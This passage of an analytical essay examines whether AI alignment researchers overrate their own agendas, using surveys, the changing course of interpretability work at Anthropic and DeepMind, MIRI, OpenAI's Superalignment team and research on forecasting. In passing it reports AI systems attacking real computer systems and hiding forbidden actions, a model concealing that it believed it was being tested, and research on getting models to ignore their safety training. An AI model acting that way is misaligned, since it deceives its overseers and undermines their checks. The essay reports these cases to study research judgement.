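The company's companion survey may be more useful, because it seems to contain the data needed to test whether people favor their own cause. It covered about 250 people active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. To qualify, they had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause, such as global health, animal welfare or AI risk. Respondents reported which causes they worked on and rated a long list of causes.

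That test might also help explain a disagreement about the results. AE Studio's respondents rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk, and a commenter objected that in larger surveys the most involved members of the movement put AI risk near the top. AE Studio thought the difference probably came from who answered. If people rate their own cause more highly, a survey that recruits from many causes could easily produce a different ranking than one with more people who work on AI.

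People often choose a cause because of their moral values, so they may favour their own cause more strongly than alignment researchers favour their own agenda. To measure how much alignment researchers favour their own agenda, AE Studio would have needed its alignment survey to also ask which of the four groups of research each respondent worked on.

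## How alignment agendas fared against their researchers' expectations

When surveys find that insiders and outsiders disagree about an agenda, only later events can show who was wrong. Alignment researchers have seldom published forecasts with dates and probabilities. They have mostly announced goals and plans, and some have later explained why they changed their plans. These goals, such as Redwood's aim of a classifier that never fails, don't show what the researchers expected to achieve.

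### A deadline for interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the best-known deadline in interpretability in April 2025, when he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also forecast, more cautiously, that interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. The 2027 date is a target rather than a forecast, and nobody can score the longer-range forecast before 2030.

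Amodei based his optimism mainly on recent gains. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to a concept, in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had traced how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools. These results made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He also thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3% of them.

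Amodei compared interpretability with the speed of AI progress, and worried that AI might advance too fast for interpretability to keep up, but he didn't compare it with debate or alignment training. He still urged other companies, academics and neuroscientists to work on it. Some of them would have had to give up other safety work to do so, and he didn't estimate in his essay what that work would have achieved.

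### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Anthropic had found its features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few recognisable concepts. In 2024 the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team doesn't seem to have published any odds of success, but it probably thought well of the method, since it chose these goals.

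The team then tried the tools on a practical job, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The tools did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to recognise a concept in a model's internal activity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported this in March 2025 and said the team was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the moment.

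*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked promising for identifying misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simpler methods gave similar results. Earlier studies had reported successes, but each had examined only one example, and some had compared SAEs with weak alternatives. In a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say promising results repeatedly "tricked" them until they looked hard for a strong competing method and the advantage disappeared. They found this discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win".

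The researchers were right that the tool could find concepts, but they wrongly inferred that it found them better than a simpler method would, a mistake they later caught. Watching the tool more closely wouldn't have helped, because the missing information was about the alternative. But linear probes also read a model's internal activity, so this was a comparison between two interpretability methods. It doesn't show that anyone had overrated interpretability relative to debate.

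Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and worked on both studies, became more doubtful about the wider agenda too. In May 2025 he argued against the common view, which he said he used to believe, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He had begun the essay as a rebuttal of Amodei, whom he took to be claiming that only interpretability could reliably detect deception in advanced AI. He later added a correction because, on closer reading, Amodei hadn't explicitly said this, so Nanda had at first overestimated the confidence of another specialist in his own field.

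That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It would now work directly on problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well, choosing those where it had a comparative advantage and measuring its progress by experiment. Nanda explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He had been influenced partly by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when researchers were testing it.

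Comparative advantage compares the skills of different teams, not the prospects of their agendas. The team continued to work on interpretability after lowering its opinion of one approach to it.

### Anthropic's team changes its focus

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

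The team also had reasons unrelated to disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it is doing. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time. A team might drop a long-term project for such reasons even if it still expected the project to succeed eventually.

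Lindsey also reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method. A language model turns a snapshot of the activity into a written description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding accurate reconstruction. This doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative during training. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team checked these findings with other methods.

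Anthropic now monitors its models with systems built on tools of this kind, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Amodei's target is therefore still some way off. Anthropic will almost certainly miss it if "by 2027" meant the start of 2027, which is less than a month away, but has another twelve months if it meant the end of that year. His longer-term bet is still open, and progress with the new tools may help him win it even if nobody ever fully explains a model.

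Among the early doubters, Soares came closest to anticipating this. In 2022 he expected interpretability to play a smaller role in practice, as a "force-multiplier" for some other plan that dealt with the hard problems. The DeepMind and Anthropic teams now do roughly that kind of work. But he also doubted that the tools would keep working after a sudden jump in a system's abilities, and the changes at the two labs don't test that prediction.

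### An insider who became more hopeful

However, in November 2026, weeks before Lindsey's post, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook for interpretability might be far better than he had feared. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of the early evidence that he now thinks misled the field.

That evidence concerned neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained them by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If this was right, researchers couldn't study the neurons directly and first needed something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts. In 2019 Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found a circuit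 that they thought showed a network packing concepts together in this way. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, and as far as he knows nobody has published a second such circuit.

In 2023, about 1.7% of a language model's neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure used in a project he had started at OpenAI. He now estimates that in one modern model about 90% have a single main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The figures come from different models and tools, and he warns that they depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion paper he co-wrote, also concludes that people can describe concisely what neurons do and predict when they will respond.

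If Cammarata is right, many researchers were too pessimistic about one part of their own agenda, reading networks directly, and this made them too optimistic about another part, sparse autoencoders.

Cammarata also has reasons to be hopeful that don't depend on the evidence. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had talked to Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), who did their research in an Anthropic programme, agree in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. In their tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Classifiers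 of this kind had also outperformed sparse autoencoders, so a neuron that people can understand may still not be the best tool for detecting harmful text.

### Agent foundations at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work on agent foundations. It has lowered its expectations of its own research twice, but only the second revision clearly included agent foundations.

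In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research that involved more programming than its earlier mathematical work. Its 2018 update described the aims in general terms, but MIRI kept most of the results private. In December 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed, meaning that its two senior figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in the research to keep it as the main focus. Some MIRI researchers continued to work on agent foundations.

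This case is useful because the project was secret. Almost nobody outside MIRI could see its gains or failures, so outsiders had little basis for criticising it, and the people who gave up on it were those who knew the details. They had evidently thought it promising enough to pursue for three years, but they don't appear to have published a probability of success, so we can't tell from their decision to stop how much they had overrated it.

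In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Later that year its agent foundations team left to continue its work elsewhere. MIRI was comparing technical research with political action, and it had become pessimistic about everyone's agenda as well as its own.

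Critics questioned whether MIRI had good grounds for concluding that further alignment efforts were doomed. One objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failures were weak evidence of what others might achieve. The same critic worried that MIRI had reached its conclusion by assuming that its own way of thinking about the problem was correct. If so, MIRI's researchers overgeneralised from the agenda they knew best, which made them underrate other people's prospects without overrating their own.

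Outsiders had doubted MIRI's mathematical work long before this. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. The next year it made a much larger grant, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had been very impressed by one of MIRI's results. So doubters could change their minds too, though the programme later failed despite that result.

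People still disagree about whether agent foundations can succeed. Sceptics say that intelligence may be too complicated for a simple theory like those in physics. Defenders reply that physics and biology also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton and Darwin. One defender accepts that most people don't expect agent foundations to produce a theory as powerful as expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. But he thinks the field's leading researchers do, and that they can see the path to such a theory most clearly. They are also the most likely to have joined because they believed in that path. Insiders disagree too. One early contributor calls agent foundations an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but sees little connection between it and the AI systems companies are now building.

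### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead a new Superalignment team with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that success wasn't guaranteed, but that they were optimistic.

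This judgement concerned only whether one plan could work, although its leaders' choice of that plan implied that they preferred it to others. But in AE Studio's survey in early 2024, alignment researchers rated plans to have AI solve alignment below both interpretability and methods for controlling models.

The team published an encouraging result in December 2023. It had trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, and GPT-4 did far better than that model on language tasks. Five months later Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team. Leike said that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic to continue working on alignment.

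OpenAI's team lasted only ten of its planned 48 months, so its end doesn't show whether its method would have worked. But organisational failure still affects an agenda's prospects, because a plan that would work with enough computing power will produce nothing without it. Kahneman's curriculum expert counted teams that gave up, whatever their reasons. A forecaster who took that approach in 2023 would have allowed for the chance of OpenAI losing interest, even if she was sure the method would work.

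Other researchers have continued to pursue the idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The automated researchers' best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from human ideas didn't improve the AI systems' results.

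This is progress towards an automated alignment researcher, and it makes the Superalignment plan look more plausible than many people thought in 2024. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure. They contrast this work with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight, where an automated researcher's mistakes might go unnoticed. Aligning a superintelligence would require solving problems of that kind. The original deadline falls in July 2027, so even with the team gone, it is too early to say that its leaders were wrong about how long the work would take.

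### Two judgements of alignment training

Two reports from Anthropic in 2026 appear to disagree about how well alignment training generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that some of it carries over to very different situations. After they trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, also helped. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

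Both can be right, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that certain kinds of training can carry over, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. If developers tried twenty kinds of training and five carried over, a paper about the five would be correct, and so would a remark that training often fails to carry over. Kutasov and colleagues even found a failure of the kind Lindsey describes. When they trained models directly on cases like those in the test, scores on that test improved but the results of separate audits didn't.

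The standards for generalisation may also differ between the two reports. Chen and colleagues' methods also worked on a new test of the same fault, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Someone who wants to reduce flattery might call that excellent generalisation, but someone who wants a model to have good character everywhere might not, because its other behaviour could be unchanged.

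The contrast between the two reports can't show whether people favour their own agenda, because the reports cover different questions about one agenda and neither compares it with interpretability. The good news did come from an alignment training study and the bad news from an interpretability researcher, Lindsey, whose team also studies how training generalises, so poor generalisation makes its work more important. But Lindsey was also frank about the difficulties of interpretability in the same post, and the two statements would look much the same if both teams were accurately reporting what they had seen.

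### Soares on other people's plans

Soares made the broadest critique of alignment agendas in 2022, when he assessed whether about a dozen plans would help keep an AI system aligned through a "sharp left turn". He expects such a turn, in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. He concluded that most of the plans wouldn't help.

One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that this assumes the hard part is solved, because nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system directed at truthfulness or any other goal. Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one had learned. He thought the first system might develop concepts that the second couldn't interpret, just when people most needed the reports. He thought John Wentworth's research on whether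 different minds arrive at the same basic concepts did address the central problem, but he doubted it would work.

Wentworth's theoretical approach is also one of the closest to MIRI's tradition, so Soares could have been favouring familiar work. But MIRI had given up on its main research project two years earlier, with his agreement, so he wasn't protecting an agenda he thought was succeeding. He may have judged every plan by the problem he considered most important, and researchers who share his view of that problem tend to work on similar things.

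The essay also seems to fit the claim that researchers see little of other agendas, although Soares was unusually open about the limits of his knowledge. He wrote his objections as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he was probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways. He apologised for not having discussed the plans with them more deeply. He struggled to find anything he recognised as a plan in Evan Hubinger's writing, and added that he might not have understood it.

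Critics have mostly attacked Soares's standard. Soares drew an analogy with human beings, whose abilities grew suddenly once culture began to accumulate knowledge that wasn't in their genes. Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the growth was sudden because most of what earlier generations learned had been lost when they died. AI training involves no such loss, so Pope saw no reason to expect a similar jump. If Pope is right, a plan could fail Soares's test and still work. The plans' results so far can't settle the matter, because Soares's objections concern what would happen after the jump.

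In a 2023 post, *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack*, Soares also complained that talented newcomers with their own vision nearly always started a new line of research and did little to speed up anyone else's. If this was typical, four times as many such researchers wouldn't solve the problem in a quarter of the time. He didn't blame them, because he thought new fields often grow this way until somebody finds results solid enough to build on.

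This is consistent with researchers paying little attention to other agendas, since people who don't need each other's results have less reason to follow them. But it doesn't show that researchers overrate their own agendas. A researcher could start a new agenda because she thinks the existing ones have enough people, or because it suits her skills.

One respondent accepted his examples but pointed to interpretability and scalable oversight, where several groups worked on related problems and the number of researchers had grown quickly. The respondent added that promising directions tend to attract more researchers, so an idea that someone has pursued for years without persuading anyone to join may not be very productive. However, sparse autoencoders attracted many researchers before anyone had compared them thoroughly with simpler methods, so their popularity was a poor guide to how useful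 they would be.

### What the cases can support

The table sets out what the main cases reveal about people's expectations.

| Work | Stated expectation | Compared with rival agendas? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability at Anthropic | A goal for 2027 and a bet on 2030 to 2035 | No | Focus has moved to tools for near-term use |
| Sparse autoencoders at DeepMind | A main goal in 2024, without odds | No | Lower priority since simpler probes did better |
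| MIRI's research begun in 2017 | Main focus, without odds | No | Largely failed, according to MIRI in 2020 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment plan | Success within four years, without odds | No | Team disbanded in 2024; deadline not yet reached |

None of these people said that their agenda had better prospects than the others, so the cases are not evidence of overplacement. They may be evidence of overestimation, but this is uncertain without stated probabilities.

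A string of downgrades doesn't prove that researchers were overconfident, because an accurate forecaster who works on long shots will usually be disappointed. If she gives each of ten agendas a 10% chance and is right on average, nine will fail and one will succeed. Her estimate falls by 10 points in nine cases and rises by 90 in the other, so the average change is

0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 90 = 0.

If she had given each agenda a 50% chance and nine had still failed, the average change would be

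0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 50 = −40 points,

which would be strong evidence of overestimation. The public record would look the same in both cases, with nine announcements of failure and one of success.

Insiders made several of the downgrades themselves. MIRI wrote off its own project, DeepMind's team published its negative results, and Redwood's researchers admitted overstating what their adversarial training had achieved. These admissions would be unlikely if working on an agenda made people unable to see its faults. But insiders can be quicker to abandon a method than the agenda it belongs to. DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams still work on interpretability, and only MIRI moved most of its effort to something else.

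These cases are also easier to remember, because a team that publishes a frank account of its failure attracts far more attention than one that quietly moves on. If 40 projects disappointed their researchers and only 10 teams said so publicly, a reader who knew only those 10 would think that insiders nearly always admit their mistakes, when three-quarters of the teams hadn't. Critics benefit too, because people remember the sceptic who doubted a project that failed more readily than the one who doubted a project that worked. Nobody keeps a record of what alignment researchers and their critics predicted, so the forgotten cases can't be counted.

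## What could correct the judgement, and whether correction helps the field

If researchers do overrate their own agenda, the right remedy depends on the cause. Someone who ignores how earlier projects turned out needs to see the records of those projects. If she has never compared her agenda with another, she needs to be asked to do so. Some remedies lower everyone's estimates without changing how the agendas rank, so they would correct overestimation but not overplacement, which is ranking one's own agenda too high relative to others.

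### Forecasting from past projects

Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds how widely its results varied, and guesses where the new project will fall among them. She then moves her guess towards the class average. In Lovallo and Kahneman's version, which appears in *The outside view*, this adjustment works like the correction for the optimizer's curse, except that the weight is the correlation between such guesses and actual results.

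Suppose an interpretability researcher expects to reach a goal in two years, similar projects took six on average, and the correlation between forecast and actual times is 0.25. Her corrected forecast is 6 + 0.25 × (2 − 6) = 5 years. If she had already used the six-year average as her forecast for another agenda, such as debate, the correction shrinks her own agenda's apparent lead from four years to one.

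The best evidence for the method comes from construction. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that projects cost an average of 38% more than planned before the change and 5% more after it. The first figure comes from a Treasury study of 50 large public projects and the second from 39 transport projects, so part of the drop may reflect a different mix of projects. Park also compared Britain with the United States, where planners didn't use the method. British planners set budgets they expected to keep half the time and kept them 62% of the time, while American planners aimed to keep theirs 70% of the time but did so only 53% of the time.

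The method works largely by increasing budgets, and it corrects the average much better than it predicts the cost of any one project. The British projects in Park's study still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. *Transport Appraisal Review*, which examines how Britain's Department for Transport assesses projects, similarly calls estimates of optimism bias "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects".

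That is a serious limitation for anyone choosing between agendas. If a funder puts interpretability, debate and agent foundations in one class of ambitious research programmes, of which 10% succeeded, the procedure will pull all three estimates towards 10%. The estimates may then be about right on average, but their ranking will stay the same. To change the ranking, the funder needs a separate class for each agenda, and there may be too few past cases to fill those classes. In *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, the reviewers agree that the method suits typical overruns, especially early in a project, but want better evidence for the claim that 20 to 30 similar projects are enough. Most alignment agendas have fewer close precedents than that.

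Reference-class forecasting can also fail on a particular project. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* describes a Danish project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives although its planners had used the method, and argues that the people who prepare such estimates bring their own biases to them. One failure is weak evidence against a method meant to be right only on average, but the point about biases applies to any researcher who chooses her own reference class.

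People may also ignore the track record when they have a good story. *The outside view* describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan on treatments for an invented disease. Only 39% of participants chose a treatment with a 90% success rate when it came with a story about a patient who did badly, but 78% chose a treatment with a 30% success rate when it came with an encouraging story. A researcher knows many stories about her own agenda, so it would be safer for her to settle on the reference class and its success rate before she thinks about the agenda's details.

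### Scoring forecasts of milestones

Alignment researchers could build up a record of their own by making dated forecasts of milestones. The usual way to score them is the Brier score, the squared error that Rastogi and colleagues used for the NeurIPS forecasts:

(probability − outcome)².

The outcome is again 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower scores are better. Suppose teams reach 25% of their milestones. The table compares a researcher who gives every milestone a 70% chance, also the median estimate among the NeurIPS authors, with one who gives every milestone a 25% chance.

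| Forecast | Score when the team succeeds | Score when it fails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Always 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The average gives success a weight of 25% and failure a weight of 75%. In general, if the true success rate is q and a forecaster always says p, her average score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)².

She can reduce the first part only by telling the milestones apart. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong rate, and it is zero only when she states the true one. Exaggeration therefore always worsens her expected score.

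Giving every milestone a 25% chance is honest but not much use to someone deciding what to fund. Suppose a third researcher gives half the milestones a 50% chance and the other half no chance, and that half of the first group and none of the second are reached. Her average score is (0.25 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.125, which is better than 0.19 because she knows which milestones are within reach.

To detect overplacement, researchers would also have to forecast other agendas' milestones. If a researcher gives her own agenda's milestones 60% and another agenda's 30%, and each agenda reaches 30% of them, her Brier score will be 0.30 on her own and 0.21 on the other's, because she was too hopeful only about her own. Asking the other team to forecast the same milestones would also make it harder for her to pick easy ones, since a funder learns little from a milestone that everybody gives 95%.

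It's less certain that scoring would improve researchers' judgement. In Moore and Healy's quizzes, feedback didn't noticeably help students judge how they had done compared with others. Experienced NeurIPS authors also forecast badly, though most had probably never written down a probability and gone back to check it.

### Asking for a comparison

A researcher who confuses an absolute judgement with a relative one needs to compare agendas explicitly. If a funder asks her to rank her own agenda against four others, she can't put all five near the top, and she has to think about the others at least briefly.

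But a ranking is only as good as the knowledge behind it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 researchers pairs of ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had done better in published tests. Five people with a background in the topic judged each pair, and alignment was one of the topics. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, which is about chance. Picking the most accurate person on each topic after the fact raised this only to 60%. With so few pairs, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have been better than chance. But they were judging under favourable conditions, since they had no stake in most of the ideas and were comparing two methods side by side in a field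 they knew.

Direct comparison can also add errors, as some of the psychological studies found. To limit these, a funder could first ask researchers for a probability of success and a short argument for each agenda, with the same definition of success and the same deadline, and then ask for a ranking. If a researcher gives interpretability and debate 20% each but ranks interpretability first, the funder can ask why. The researcher may think success in interpretability would matter more, or only that the work suits her better.

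### Panels of close and distant reviewers

Funders can also ask people who don't work on the agenda. Reviewers whose own work is close to it may know more but also favour work like their own, as Li found at the NIH, so a panel of insiders and outsiders is a reasonable compromise. Each agenda's panel needs the same share of insiders, though, or the agenda with the most insiders will gain an advantage, as it would in a survey.

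A mixed panel is also less useful if its members copy each other. In *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested whether reviewers change their scores after seeing other people's. The setting was a prize competition for ways to apply computing to medical problems, in which 277 researchers at American medical schools scored 47 proposals. Most then saw a range of invented scores, presented as other reviewers', and could revise their own. They changed 47% of their scores, nearly always by one point on an eight-point scale. A control group of 30 could also revise but saw no other scores, and none of them changed anything.

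Reviewers changed their scores about as often when the scores they were shown supposedly came from their own discipline (48%) as when they came from another (46%). In principle, a reviewer has more to learn from someone with different training, because the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Women changed their scores 12 percentage points more often than men, and reviewers with strong publication records changed theirs less often. If this happened in a real panel, the final scores would be closer to the initial opinions of men and well-published reviewers, whether or not those opinions were better.

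*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports this experiment and a second one. Across both, reviewers lowered their scores by an average of 0.75 points after seeing harsher scores and raised them by 0.43 after seeing kinder ones. Lane and colleagues conclude that sharing scores favours safe proposals with few weaknesses. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, is less sure, because reviewers who start near the top of the scale have little room to raise their scores. Among reviewers who started in the middle, scores fell by 0.62 and rose by 0.56, a difference that could be due to chance. He thinks the experiments mainly show that scores moved closer together even though nobody had learned anything new about the proposals.

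Discussion may not help much either. Boudreau describes a Finnish study in which two panels judged the same 65 grant proposals. After discussion, the panels' scores differed by two points or more, on a six-point scale, for 26% of proposals. If each panel had averaged its reviewers' first scores instead, that would have happened for only 14%. But averages tend to fall away from the ends of a scale, which makes large gaps rarer, and agreement corrected for chance was the same for both methods. So averaging wasn't clearly better, but it was much cheaper.

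A funder judging alignment agendas could collect every score before reviewers talk to each other, and average insiders' and outsiders' scores separately. If insiders give an agenda 8 and outsiders give it 4, an overall score of 6 hides the disagreement that most needs explaining.

### AI models as outside judges

AI models have no career that depends on a research agenda, and they have become good forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accuracy) had a Brier score of 0.081 on one leaderboard in October 2025, compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, where lower is better. By the following summer, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

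A contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was 20 points. The result depended heavily on which systems were included, since a team of all 274 entrants lost by about 12 points.

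Those contests cover events that people can check within months. To test AI on research itself, Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it search for related papers. It then chose the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. In the 45 pairs that the experts had judged, it chose correctly 64.4% of the time, getting only seven more pairs right than the experts did. On 35 unpublished ideas, which the model couldn't have seen, it scored 63.6%. The models they tried without this training did no better than guessing.

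*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found that training also helped a much smaller model, which picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may need less help.

This kind of training would be hard to repeat for whole agendas. Both teams had thousands of pairs of methods in which one had beaten the other on the same test. Interpretability and debate have no common test, and very few alignment agendas have finished. For now, AI judges would be more useful for choosing between two interpretability projects, or for forecasting dated milestones, than for deciding which agenda deserves the most money.

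AI judges can also be biased towards some research topics. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, had an OpenAI model and a Google model rate the quality of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. The OpenAI model gave higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to articles about surveys, patients and students. The articles on viruses may have been better, but the two models also disagreed systematically about topics, with Google's giving relatively higher scores to machine-learning research, so at least one of them must be biased.

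A funder could use the same check on alignment agendas without knowing which is best. If one company's model consistently rates interpretability highest and another's rates debate highest, neither is a neutral judge. Agreement wouldn't prove them right, because both may have picked up the field's enthusiasm for whatever was popular from the same papers and forum posts.

### How overrating could help

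Some philosophers of science have given reasons to doubt that accurate ratings would be good for the field. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher considered a community of scientists with two methods for solving the same problem. If each scientist chooses the more promising method, nobody works on the other, and the community may have a worse chance of success than if it had divided between the two.

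Suppose ten alignment researchers can work on agenda A or agenda B, and the two succeed or fail independently.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 40% | 70% |

With five researchers on each agenda, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. This even split is better for the field than putting all ten on A, because A gains only 10 percentage points from its second five researchers. But if all ten judged the agendas correctly and each joined the one more likely to succeed, they would all work on A. If five of them wrongly believed that B had the better chance, they would work on B, and the field would get the even split.

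With five people on each agenda, B must have more than a 20% chance of success for the split to beat 60%, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If B's real chance were 5%, the split would give 52.5%, and the field would be better off if B's researchers gave up on it. B must also be able to succeed when A fails, or the split would give just 50%.

Kitcher thought that ambition could divide researchers well between agendas even if they judged the odds correctly. If all ten work on A and each is equally likely to get the credit for a success, each has a 6% chance of getting it. A researcher working alone on B would have a 10% chance, so she would do better to switch, even though A is far more likely to succeed. But the prospect of credit might not keep all five on B. Each of them has an 8% chance of getting it (40% ÷ 5), ignoring cases where both agendas succeed, while one who moved to A would have at least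 an 8.3% chance (50% ÷ 6). Slightly overrating B could be enough to make her stay.

Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that this rule divides researchers well between programmes when a second success adds little, because it draws more of them to the stronger programme than rewarding every success would, but still gives some a reason to try the weaker one. Alignment may not fit that description. If alignment training succeeded, people would still want interpretability tools to check the result, so a second success could be worth a lot. It's also seldom clear that an agenda has succeeded, and researchers get much of their credit for promising papers long before they know whether theirs works. Credit may therefore do less to spread researchers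 across agendas than it does in Strevens's account.

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman gave a different reason for letting scientists be stubborn. His example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

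Zollman modelled scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods and learn from their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with. If everyone sees every result at once, a run of bad luck can persuade them all to give up the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would show their mistake. The modelled scientists avoid this if they share fewer results, or if they start with opinions so strong that a few failures don't change their minds. But if both are true, they may never stop disagreeing about which method is better.

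The last result matters most for alignment. If researchers see little of other agendas, they have limited information, and years of commitment to one agenda could give them strong opinions. A field with both would have the combination that fails in Zollman's model. Correcting one might be enough, for instance by circulating every agenda's results and failures more widely without trying to change enthusiasts' opinions. Alignment researchers may also have less time to settle a disagreement than ulcer researchers did.

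### What a funder should correct for

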